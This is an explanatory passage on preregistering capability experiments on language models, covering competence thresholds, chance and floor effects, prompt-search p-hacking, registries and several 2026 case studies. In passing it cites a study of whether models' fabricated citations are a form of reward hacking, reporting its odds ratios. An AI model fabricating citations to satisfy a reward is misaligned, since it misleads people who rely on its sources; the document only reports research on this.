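# Preregistering capability experiments on language models and checking that the task is within the model's ability

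## Why the model must be able to do the task

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions or work through a puzzle. A capability experiment is a controlled test of what a model can do or how it does it. Usually the experimenter gives the model a set of items with known answers and counts how many it gets right. The model's base accuracy is the share it gets right before the experimenter changes anything. That figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Accuracy is at floor when it is so close to chance or zero that a real effect can no longer show, and at ceiling when it is so close to 100% that an effect is hidden in the same way.

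Researchers preregister an experiment by publicly recording its hypotheses, design and analysis, with a time stamp, before they collect the data. Analyses fixed before they see the data are confirmatory, and all others are exploratory. The distinction matters because most data allow many analyses, and someone who has seen the results can choose, in good faith, the one that came out well. An exploratory finding may still be right, but it needs a new test. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of early word learning, lists seven registered hypotheses and marks only two as confirmatory. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) has four confirmatory hypotheses, which came from a pilot, and reports their tests before any exploratory result.

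Some researchers use "pre-registered" more loosely. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for a prediction saved in a time-stamped file in the project's own repository, together with a digital fingerprint of the file. The paper acknowledges that no third-party registry holds these records, so outsiders have less to check them against.

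### Measuring an ability and presupposing it

Some capability experiments measure the ability itself, so a low score is a valid result. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and language models a made-up verb, "blorked", in active sentences only, and then tested whether they could place the right nouns around it in the passive. People did about as well in the passive as in the active, but the models did worse in the two experiments whose nouns suggested no common English verb.

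Other experiments study questions that presuppose the ability, such as how the model reasons, whether its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) makes any difference, or what an internal signal encodes. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) described small graphs to models in text, with two possible first moves, A and B, and asked for the letter of the better one. Sion used this task to test whether the model's internal state just before the answer contains information about the route the model will not take, and trained a decoder, a small auxiliary program, to read that route from the internal state.

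A model that picks A or B at random cannot be used to test whether models represent rejected alternatives. If the decoder finds nothing, the reason may be that models do not represent them, or that this one never worked out either route. Sion had therefore registered a competence threshold of 70%, the minimum base accuracy a model must reach before the main test. The first model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose correctly on only 9 of 16 graphs at the shallowest depth (56.25%), so Sion stopped working with that model without testing the hypothesis about unchosen routes.

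A larger model, Gemma-4-31B-it, later passed with 60 correct choices out of 60 on such graphs. The registered decoder still failed on this model. It got both members of a pair of graphs right in 2.0% of cases, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. This negative result is more informative because inability to do the task no longer explains it. It still doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the decoder may have been too weak, and Sion's later diagnostics gave some reason to think so.

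A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so the model must be able to do the task and the measuring instrument must be able to pick up the effect. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) states this condition but acknowledges that its own study neither registered nor ran a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to be present. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans before data collection, cites a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth as its signature example of such a control.

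### What guessing hides

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model's chain of thought contributes to its answers on a task with 200 two-option items. She deletes the written reasoning and makes the model answer at once. If the model gets 180 items right with its reasoning and about 100 without it, its accuracy has fallen by about forty percentage points, which is easy to detect. But a model that is only guessing gets about 100 right either way, so the experimenter sees no change. She would see the same result if the model could do the task well and its written reasoning played no part in its answers.

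A little algebra gives the size of the problem. Suppose that the model really solves a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest at the chance level *c*. Its base accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

An intervention that removes the ability entirely lowers accuracy to chance, *c*, so the largest observable fall from a base accuracy of *a* is *a* − *c*. With two options, that is 40 points from a base accuracy of 90% and 20 points from 70%. For Qwen3-4B, with a base accuracy of 56.25%, it would have been about 6 points, or one of Sion's 16 items.

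When a model scores at chance on a task, researchers can detect an intervention that improves its performance but not one that harms it. The reverse is true when the model already has the maximum score.

The algebra also assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly, which is not always true. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage of training when accuracy falls below chance because the model copies a name that occurs twice in the prompt when the other name is correct. At this stage, replacing selected components of the network raised accuracy, while removing an internal signal of the repetition from a 160-million-parameter model lowered it further. A score well below 50% on a two-option task therefore suggests that the model is consistently biased toward the wrong answer. Researchers can study that bias, but the score is no better than a chance-level one as a basis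 for questions that assume the model can do the task.

### The circularity to avoid

The obvious remedy is to admit only models that can do the task, but this predetermines the result if the threshold applies to the outcome under study. Suppose researchers want to know whether language models can notice a hidden change of rule. If they drop every model that scores below 80% on noticing it, they'll report that the models notice it.

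Selecting items can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the experimenter runs the guessing model on the 200 items and keeps only those it answers correctly, because she wants to intervene only on items the model can answer correctly. This leaves about 100 items, with a base accuracy of 100%. She then deletes the reasoning and runs the model again, and it guesses about 50 of them right. The fifty-point drop looks like an effect of deleting the reasoning, but the model cannot do the task and was guessing both times. Using fresh items for the main comparison would have prevented this error.

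PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans in advance, asks authors to specify checks such as the absence of floor and ceiling effects. These checks must be "outcome-neutral", meaning that they are designed before anyone knows the results and are independent of the main hypotheses. If a crucial check fails, the platform may in severe cases reject the finished paper. BMC Biology, in its registered reports guidelines, also asks for checks that are "orthogonal to the experimental hypotheses".

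*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to keep a screening check independent of the outcome. People and models saw one of four nonsense words at a time and answered "left" or "right". Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning. Someone who grasps the reversal after one error can answer the other three words correctly when they next appear, and accuracy on those trials is the outcome. The screening check was independent of this outcome because it used different trials, the ones just before each reversal, when anyone who had learned the current rule should be answering correctly. Zeng and Wang dropped sessions that did not beat chance on these pre-reversal trials.

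The people, however, also had to reach 80% accuracy over the whole session, inference trials included, and 17 of 58 human sessions fell short. By a rough calculation from the design, in a block averaging between 23 and 24 trials, a person who infers the reversal makes about one error and can reach 96%, while someone who relearns each word separately makes about four and cannot get much above 83%. Diligent people who never inferred the reversal therefore had little room for further errors. The methods describe no such rule for the models, and this difference may partly explain Zeng and Wang's finding that people infer more often than models.

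### Excluding people and excluding models

Studies of people commonly drop participants who fail a training criterion. Wilson and Frank required 90% accuracy on the last block of training, at least 75% on filler sentences with real verbs, and better-than-chance accuracy on active test sentences. These rules, together with a limit on long breaks, removed 16 of 56 people in one experiment and 22 of 62 in the other. None of the criteria tested passives of the new verb, so the exclusions could not have directly produced the result, but they did limit it to people who had learned where the nouns go in active sentences.

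Screening has different consequences for models than for human participants. Participants are a sample from a population, and when a third of them drop out, the 40 who remain represent a somewhat narrower population. Models are few, and the researcher chooses them. Sion screened four models and only Gemma-4-31B-it passed, so all the later results concern that model. The result does not mean that a quarter of language models can do the task. More runs do not solve this problem because they do not add models. Zeng and Wang's 328 sessions with open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) came from only 11 models.

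A threshold on a hard task will also tend to select the largest models, and what holds for them may not hold for small ones. In Zeng and Wang's data, the share of sessions with inference rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.83. Since researchers can keep trying models until one passes, readers also need to know which ones failed, and Sion lists all four.

### Competence and performance

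This reasoning rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky made standard in linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows of the language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, perhaps when tired or distracted. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails one on familiar material because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that evaluators of language models worry almost exclusively about success without competence.

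Animal behaviour researchers have argued for decades about cases like the anxious student's. Bitterman pointed out in 1965 that when fish did badly at learning reversed rules, the cause might be a "contextual variable" such as hunger or the sensory and motor demands of the apparatus. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* recounts this history and the objection that nobody can list all such variables, so nobody can rule them all out. The paper answers that some of the variables matter more than others. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* is more pessimistic, saying that it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed. Experimenters can at least check the basics, which according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* are that the animal can perceive the stimuli, can handle the apparatus and wants to take part. Even so, when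 triggerfish failed to swim around a transparent barrier to reach food, *Differential captivity and experiential conditions* could not rule out that the fish had not understood the task.

Language models have their own contextual variables. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens a failure to count its letters to a limit of perception more than of thought. Such a cause changes the conclusion of a study that measures the ability. If the study instead presupposes the ability, its main hypothesis remains untested whether the model lacked the skill or failed because of the format, since either way it did not perform the task under the conditions of the experiment, though the cause still matters for deciding what to do next.

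A competence threshold is a threshold on performance, so passing it does not prove competence. Sion writes that "competence does not imply planning". Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Gemma chose correctly on 48 of 60 deeper graphs, and if it guessed whenever it had no solution, about a quarter of those correct choices were guesses. Other correct answers may come from a shortcut. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions, and success through memorised answers does not count. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) set a stricter requirement, that the model's answers depend on the properties that make them correct. In "the chickens cross the road", for example, the verb should depend only on whether the subject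 is singular or plural. They test for this dependence by altering the model's internal representations.

Asking each question in two forms is a test that takes less effort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports paired results for GPT-4.1 on chains of statements about what stands in front of what. On the longest chains, of length 1,024, the model's mean accuracy was 73.1%, which would pass a 70% threshold, but it got both members of a pair right in only 56.8% of cases and only one right in about a third. Sion's second competence check guarded against this by also counting the pairs of shallow graphs in which both choices were correct, and Gemma got both right in all 30 pairs.

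## What to write down before the experiment

Thresholds, paired questions and fresh items protect a study only if the experimenter registers them before seeing the results. Studies of language models need preregistration more than most, because an experimenter can often rerun the whole study in minutes, as many times as she likes.

### Why searching for a result is easy

Suppose the competence check is 70% on 16 two-option items, as it was for the first model Sion screened. A model that guesses will get the required 12 or more right about 3.8% of the time. Now suppose the experimenter rewrites the prompt after each failure and tries up to 20 wordings. If the model's guesses are independent from one wording to the next, the chance that at least one wording passes is

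1 − (1 − 0.038)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The experimenter may believe that the last prompt was clearer than the earlier ones, and sometimes it will be, but a reader who sees only the last prompt cannot tell whether it was.

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that allow it in this field. Some also arise in studies of people, such as which outliers to drop. Others are specific to language models: which model and version to use, how random its choice of words should be, how many tokens it may use, which tools it gets, and how to handle refusals.

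To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to drift toward a number seen just before. She combined nine models with three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index, typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people, ranged from below zero to above 1. By choosing among the versions, a researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro offers the range only as an illustration, and it probably overstates how much a researcher could change the result, because part of the spread comes from the five questions, which many studies would average over.

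### The registration, item by item

The form on AsPredicted, an online registry, has eight fields: whether data exist yet, the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the conditions, the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size and anything else. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) explains what a language-model study should enter in each field.

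**Hypothesis and outcome.** An experimenter who deletes a model's written reasoning could register that accuracy on 200 named items will fall by at least ten percentage points when the model must answer immediately. She should not register a claim as vague as "reasoning matters". Thomas and colleagues want the outcome written as a formula over valid outputs, with a definition of "valid".

**Model version.** Vaccaro asks for the model's full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than "GPT-4", and the date of access, since a provider can change the model behind a name. For an open-weight model, the registration gives a hash of the parameter file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and any quantization (rounding of parameters to save memory). Providers also withdraw or restrict models, and a registration can specify beforehand how to handle this. During the essay-scoring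 study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted one of the registered models. The researchers kept its scores for one collection of essays, named no substitute, and reported the affected analysis with and without that model.

**Prompts and settings.** The registration gives the prompts word for word, including the system prompt and any worked examples. It also gives the limit on output length, the number of items per prompt, and the temperature and other decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The number of items per prompt can change the results. When Thomas and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 100 human-written peer reviews, it labelled none as AI-generated when given them one at a time, but 13 when given them in batches of ten.

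**Parsing, retries and exclusions.** A program usually has to extract the answer from the model's text, and the experimenter needs rules for text it cannot parse. Thomas and colleagues accepted an output only if it contained one allowed label. They reran an invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if it was still invalid. They discarded a model's results if more than half its outputs were invalid. Such rules can determine whether a model passes a competence check. A model that gives 105 right answers, 35 wrong ones and 60 that the program cannot parse scores 75% if the experimenter drops the unparseable ones and 52.5% if she counts them as errors.

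For the **competence check**, the registration needs the items, the prompt, the threshold and what the researchers will do if the model fails. Forms tend to leave this out. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists 15 questions for engineering experiments in natural language processing (NLP), and none is about whether the system can do the task. Thomas and colleagues put the check under exclusions, as a "surrogate task" that the model must pass on specified data. Vaccaro allows for registration in stages, with an example rule that lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%. The 20% limit would be useless on a two-option task, where chance accuracy is 50%.

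**Analysis and interpretation.** A registration can specify what each outcome will mean, as well as the statistical test and the sample size. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) words each possible claim in advance, including the claims for failure. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) assigns results to named branches. A positive, significant result on its main measure falls under "branch A+" and gets the interpretation registered for that branch.

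It is easy to leave a possible result out of the plan. The plan for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared a prompt that signalled that citations were expected with a control matched for length, but it included no interpretation for a larger effect from the control. An exploratory run on one model then produced that result, with odds ratios of 6.25 for the control and 2.79 for the citation prompt, both relative to a neutral prompt. The researchers added an interpretation before they had any confirmatory figure for the comparison.

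For the experiment on deleted reasoning, the experimenter could list four outcomes and the conclusion she would draw from each. If the model fails the competence check, she draws no conclusion about reasoning. If it passes and accuracy falls by clearly more than ten points, she concludes that the written reasoning contributes to the answers. If the confidence interval excludes a fall that large, she concludes that any contribution is smaller than ten points. If the interval includes falls both above and below ten points, she calls the result inconclusive. Without that last entry, she will be tempted to report a wide interval as evidence of no effect.

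### How the proposals differ

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote before most NLP experiments depended on a prompt. They ask about software, hardware, parameter settings and how the data are split, but not about the wording of instructions. Their questions about prior knowledge remain more relevant. They ask how familiar the researchers are with the dataset and how much their hypotheses are based on earlier work with it. For reproductions, they also ask what would count as success and with what margin of error, which could be useful to ask in other kinds of study.

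Vaccaro's template covers the full prompt and how the researcher developed it. It is fine to try fifteen wordings, but the researcher should tell the reader about all of them. Anyone planning a robustness check must list every model and prompt variant beforehand and report all of them.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers the whole project in six phases: goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register after the third phase and complete the record after the sixth, explaining every deviation. The registration can be private or public, and a team may keep successive versions in a repository as the plan develops. Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on six cases, but five were existing studies recast in its format and one was hypothetical, so it is not yet known whether teams that follow it produce better evaluations. They advise against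 using the protocol for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with settled methods.

Vaccaro expects researchers to refine prompts in a pilot before they register and to disclose what they tried. PREP-Eval puts pilots in its fourth phase, after registration, and has the team document any resulting adjustments. In a study with a competence check, an early pilot lets the experimenter discover a floor effect while she can still change the task freely. It also shows her how the model performs on the pilot items, so the registered check should use new ones.

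### Registering before the model exists

A researcher can privately run a study on a released language model, see the results and only then register the study. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the study before the model is available.

The researcher develops the prompts and the analysis on current models, as freely as she likes. She then registers the finished procedure and the families of future models that will count, defined precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the registered procedure on it as the confirmatory test. She can test later models as follow-ups.

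To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed that none were AI-generated and counted a rate of 3% or more as a false result. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day should be chosen half the time, and the researchers counted 53% or more as a false result. They ran 11 configurations, which varied the wording, decoding settings and batching, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

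On the reviews, 17 of 23 false results did not carry over from one model to the next (73.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 87.5%). On the diaries, 32 of 44 did not (72.7%, with an interval from 58.2% to 83.7%). Most of these comparisons were retrospective, between models already on the market. Thomas and colleagues filed their plan for the registered run on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not give one on Grok 4.20.

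The diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the false results could be luck. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. By a count from the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53%. If the results on successive models were unrelated, about 76% of the false results would disappear on the next model, close to the 72.7% observed. A rerun on fresh items with the same model might have removed most of them too. On the reviews, only 12% of combinations reached 53%, but 26% of the false results carried over to the next model, so some configurations seem to bias one model after another.

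Committing to one configuration probably prevents more false results than testing on a new model does. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search configurations would have found it. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who chose the most promising configuration to register, at least 60% of the false results still failed to carry over. They also built true effects of known size into the diary data, and the next model detected these about as often as a second test of the same model did.

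A researcher who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of only 10.3 days. The larger problem for a capability experiment is that nobody knows whether the unreleased model can do the task. Even on these simple two-way choices, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave none on the diaries.

Thomas and colleagues allow researchers to register a minimum benchmark score, a maximum rate of invalid output or a surrogate task, along with a rule for moving on to the next eligible model. A competence threshold can be registered this way. The researcher may have to wait through several releases for a model that meets it, and she must report the models that failed. The next model may also be so capable that it scores at ceiling on items that are moderately difficult for current models. A study like Sion's has even fewer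 candidates, because reading a model's internal state requires open weights.

### What "preregistered" can mean

A registration is easier to check if it is in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which supplies a date that the researcher does not control. However, according to van Miltenburg and colleagues, OSF lets researchers hide an entry under embargo for up to four years, and AsPredicted lets them keep one private indefinitely. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* was registered on OSF on 28 October 2026, and its researchers began querying the models later that day, but readers cannot compare the plan with the paper until the embargo ends.

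Other studies keep the plan in their own code repository, as does *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which releases the documents with the code. The date of such a plan is hard to verify, because researchers can set the dates in their own repository by hand, and a hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not when they computed it. The local records in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* have this weakness, though the paper states which three items it fixed in advance and which predictions it computed only after the main experiments.

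A repository can tie the plan to the run, which a registry entry alone cannot do. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) committed the decision rules for one series 18 seconds before the run started, and the output file records the version of the repository that produced it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does something similar for the model by recording the server's fingerprint for each scoring session. For its fourth study, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) combines an OSF entry timed to the minute, a hash of the plan and a frozen version of the repository. Combining these methods takes little extra work, and readers have to take much less on trust.

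A dated registration is of limited use if the researcher already knew the answer, so it should also say what she had seen. For NLP, Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish between the dataset, the system's outputs and human judgements of those outputs. They consider it typically fine to register when the dataset is public but the outputs and scores do not exist yet. In a capability experiment, the registration should also disclose any earlier run of the competence check, because an experimenter who already knows that the model scores 85% can set the threshold at 80% without risking a failed check.

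### Amendments and deviations

It matters whether a plan changes before or after the researcher has seen the data concerned. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) has examples of both. An amendment made before data collection enlarged the panel from five models to seven. During the study, the researchers replaced the registered outcome, a coherence rating by three experts, with an automatic check of whether the model recognised that a question had no determinate answer. They also set aside 46 items that needed the experts, which left 31. The paper discloses these changes, but the study no longer tests the registered outcome.

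Some plans include rules for revising them. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), coders classified documents, and the plan let the researchers change the coding rules after the pilot if they raised the version number, logged the reason and recoded the pilot documents. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* dates each amendment and notes which results were known at the time. In one entry, the researchers disclose that the study included only 12 of the 23 registered checkpoints (saved versions of models) and that they already had their confirmatory null result when they wrote the entry, so readers can discount it accordingly.

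The studies differ widely in how they treat deviations from the registered plan. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, an unlogged deviation voids the registration of that experiment. *What Does a Harness Repair?* is stricter, since any recorded deviation makes every claim of the study "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on its fourth study. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* discloses eight deviations and six code corrections but keeps its registered conclusions. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) falls in between. It dropped a planned human audit and, following a fallback written in advance, gave its metric a more modest name and withdrew the claims that depended on the audit.

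Automatically downgrading an analysis after any change prevents researchers from arguing for exceptions, but it treats trivial changes as severely as serious ones. A graded rule seems better. A change to the model, prompt, items, outcome or competence threshold would make the affected analysis exploratory, while a change to the logging software would only need to be disclosed. Lowering the threshold after a model has failed to meet it is a serious change, and *Located but Not Releasable* forbids it.

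### The dispute in NLP

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied to van Miltenburg and colleagues in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for preregistration and one against. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers would assess each plan before the work began, which is more demanding than filing a form.

Their sceptic argues that much good work on language models starts from curiosity about what a model does, and that nobody could have listed its findings in advance. The sceptic also worries that if registration became a mark of quality, supervisors would steer students toward safe hypotheses. The defender answers that exploratory work need not be registered, and van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following up an exploratory finding with a registered replication on new data. This leaves researchers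 free to explore, but it doesn't answer the objection that they may be rewarded less for doing so.

The sceptic also points out that a researcher can look at the data first and register only the hypothesis that worked. Registering before data collection would prevent this, but most NLP papers reuse existing datasets. Vaccaro would require the pilot history, which a dishonest researcher can falsify at some risk of exposure. Thomas and colleagues have a stronger answer, which is to register before the model is released, when nobody can look at its results. Registering before release does not stop a researcher from privately registering many versions and reporting one, though AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and OSF eventually makes registrations public.

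On publication bias, van Miltenburg and colleagues expect reviewers who judge a plan before seeing the results to treat negative findings fairly. The sceptic replies that negative findings in NLP are scarce because they are hard to establish. A technique that fails once may still work with another model, dataset or implementation, whereas one success is enough to show that it can work. This is a good argument against broad negative claims, but a weaker one against a narrow registered claim, such as that a particular model that passed its competence check loses less than ten points of accuracy when its reasoning is deleted.

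Søgaard and colleagues raise two further worries about incentives. Researchers might rush to register ideas to claim them, and they might defend a result harder if they had publicly predicted it. Private registration reduces the rush, but two groups may then unknowingly do the same study. On the second worry, they offer an argument but no data.

The two sides disagree most about whether cheap, fast replication reduces the need for preregistration. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Søgaard and colleagues likewise argue that NLP corrects its mistakes quickly because its materials are open and its experiments are fast to repeat. But a researcher who reruns the published code repeats only the version that its authors selected, and will often get the same result. To expose the selection,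 someone would have to try the other versions, and Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do so.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that NLP should require registration only for confirmatory work where a false positive would have serious consequences, as in medical or legal applications. Carro and colleagues favour registration, but they similarly say that their protocol is most valuable for audits, external reviews and high-stakes decisions.

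## Competence thresholds in registered studies

Four studies from 2026 set a competence threshold and report what happened when a model met or missed it. Two applied the threshold to whole models. The other two applied it to parts of the experiment, so a model could pass on some tasks and fail on others. Only two of the four describe the threshold as preregistered.

### Choosing a path through a graph

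In Sion's graphs, the first moves A and B lead into separate branches that end in rewards. The prompt lists the steps, and the model has to combine them to find which move leads to the larger reward. The depth of a graph is the number of steps in a branch. Sion recorded the model's choice by comparing the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next token, so every trial produced a choice, even when the model would have begun its answer with another word.

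Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 made 9 correct choices out of 16 at depth 2, missing the registered 70% threshold, and was also near chance at depths 3 and 4. After stopping work on that model, Sion wrote a new screening protocol for three models with around 32 billion parameters each. Qwen3-32B scored 61.25%, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct 55.0% and Gemma-4-31B-it 100%.

Sion gives a count only for Gemma, 40 out of 40. Qwen3-32B's 61.25% cannot come from 40 graphs with one point each, because 61.25% of 40 is 24.5. A score of 49 out of 80 would fit, and OLMo's 55.0% could be 22 out of 40 or 44 out of 80. Both models are below 70% either way. If Qwen3-32B did score 49 out of 80, it may have had some ability to do the task, though less than Sion required, because a model that guesses scores that high only about 3% of the time.

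Because a model picked for its high score may have been lucky, Sion tested Gemma again on 1,320 fresh graphs, using five criteria. Gemma met two of them with perfect scores at depth 2, on single graphs and on pairs. It met two more at depth 4, where it chose correctly on 48 of 60 single graphs and on both graphs in 45 of 60 pairs. The fifth criterion was answering in the requested format, which Gemma did on 1,255 of the 1,320 graphs (95.08%). Sion calls this a narrow pass, and if the limit was 95%, the margin was one answer.

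Sion reports Gemma's scores on these criteria but not the passing thresholds, so readers cannot tell how close its score of 48 out of 60 at depth 4 was to failing. That score matters more than the perfect score at depth 2 because the main hypothesis was about graphs of depth 4.

Sion also registered a minimum amount of usable data. The main analysis needed at least 180 pairs of depth-4 graphs with both choices correct, from at least 100 families (sets of variants of one graph). With fewer, Sion would have declared the data insufficient and given no verdict. In the final test, Gemma chose wrongly on 1,000 of 4,800 graphs and gave A and B equal probability on nine. Sion dropped these graphs, and the main analysis had 293 pairs from 200 families. Selecting correct answers does not inflate the outcome, because the study measures the decoder's accuracy, not Gemma's, but it limits the finding to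 graphs on which Gemma chose correctly.

The main hypothesis still failed. The decoder had to name an intermediate state on the unchosen route, out of six candidates, and do so better than four baselines. It scored 2.0% on pairs, no better than the 2.8% expected from independent guessing. It lost to the baseline that used simple text features and the model's choice, and it did no better than two others. The only baseline it beat averaged the representations of the words in the prompt and got no pair right.

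Sion set a threshold for the model but not for the decoder. Later diagnostics showed that the decoder could not reliably identify even states on the chosen route that appeared in the prompt. An improved decoder named the unchosen state in both members of 68.8% of pairs. However, only two states were possible at that depth, and a control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other one did better, at 81.8%.

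Sion redesigned the graphs to block this shortcut and registered a threshold for the new decoder, which had to pick the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. It did so 39.9% of the time, so Sion classed the result on unchosen routes as inconclusive. In follow-up work that Sion treats as exploratory, the decoder reached 88.6% with more data and a different layer of the network. It then identified the unchosen continuation in 52.1% of cases, where guessing gives 50% (p = 0.18). The redesign may also have made the task harder for Gemma, which chose correctly on about 72% of the new graphs. That possibility is a reason to repeat a competence check whenever the task changes.

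### Exact answers on two sets of data

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked whether a model's internal representation of an operation such as "next" carries over from one set of symbols to another. She used the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the sixteen four-digit binary strings. The operations were next, previous and mirror image, which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

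For the number 3, for example, Shan recorded the model's internal state when the prompt asked for the previous number and when it asked for the next one, then subtracted the second state from the first. She added this difference to the internal state for the letter i when the prompt asked for the next letter. If the operation carries over from numbers to letters, the model's answer should shift from j toward h. The test makes little sense if the model doesn't reliably answer j when asked for the next letter and h when asked for the previous one.

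An early version of the study ended at its competence check. In a preliminary stage, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer in the exact form required 91.5% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model for the main experiment, did so on only 60.6% of 720 prompts and passed in 11 of 36 combinations of conditions. It therefore failed Shan's strict check, and she did not run the intervention experiment planned for that stage.

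For the next stage, Shan judged smaller units separately. Each candidate combined one prompt wording, two sets of symbols and an ordered pair of operations, such as "from next to previous". Two wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations gave 36 candidates. Each candidate had four slices, one for each symbol set with each operation, and the model had to give the exact answer for at least 14 of the 16 symbols in every slice. This rule is demanding, since a guess among 16 symbols is right about 6% of the time. Shan also required at least 12 symbols to be usable for the intervention in both directions. These were 12 of 16 for next and previous, but 12 of 14 for the other pairs of operations, because she left out the two symbols for which both operations give the same answer.

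Shan fixed the new rule before she saw the data it applied to, but after the same 7-billion-parameter model had failed the earlier check. This seems reasonable, because she did not lower a threshold and then reuse the old results. She did, however, know roughly where the model was weak when she chose the rule.

Shan ran the whole procedure on "construction" data and again on separate "confirmation" data, recomputing eligibility each time. In construction, 12 candidates were eligible and five passed the main test. In confirmation, only six were eligible and three passed. One candidate, from next to previous with integers and letters, passed both times. Of the other four that passed in construction, two were no longer eligible in confirmation, and two were eligible but failed the main test. If Shan had reused the eligibility results from construction, she would have tested at least six candidates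 that no longer met her rule.

Both datasets covered all 16 symbols, and the model always produced its most probable token, so neither harder symbols nor random sampling can explain the drop from 12 to six. Presumably the prompts differed in some other way that affected the model's competence. In confirmation, the model gave exact answers to 243 of 288 prompts in the two main wordings (84.4%), so an average would have hidden the problem. The errors were concentrated in particular slices, and one bad slice was enough to rule out a candidate.

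Shan kept the ineligible candidates in the statistical analysis and assigned each a p-value of 1. She corrected for 36 tests using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The surviving candidate's p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.007. If she had corrected only for the eligible candidates, each failed competence check would have made it easier for the remaining candidates to reach significance.

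Shan prespecified her threshold but did not register it. She recorded the rules in a private audit trail, which she says was not a public registry, before she had access to the confirmation data.

### Checking competence on an abstract version

In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) checked competence on a simpler version of their main task, which tested whether models use a limited budget of tools sensibly. In each session, 60 problems of eight types arrive one at a time. The model may build at most three tools, and each tool then handles every later problem of its type. Three of the types make up about 85% of the problems, but the model doesn't know which. A sensible policy is to wait until a type appears a second time before building a tool for it.

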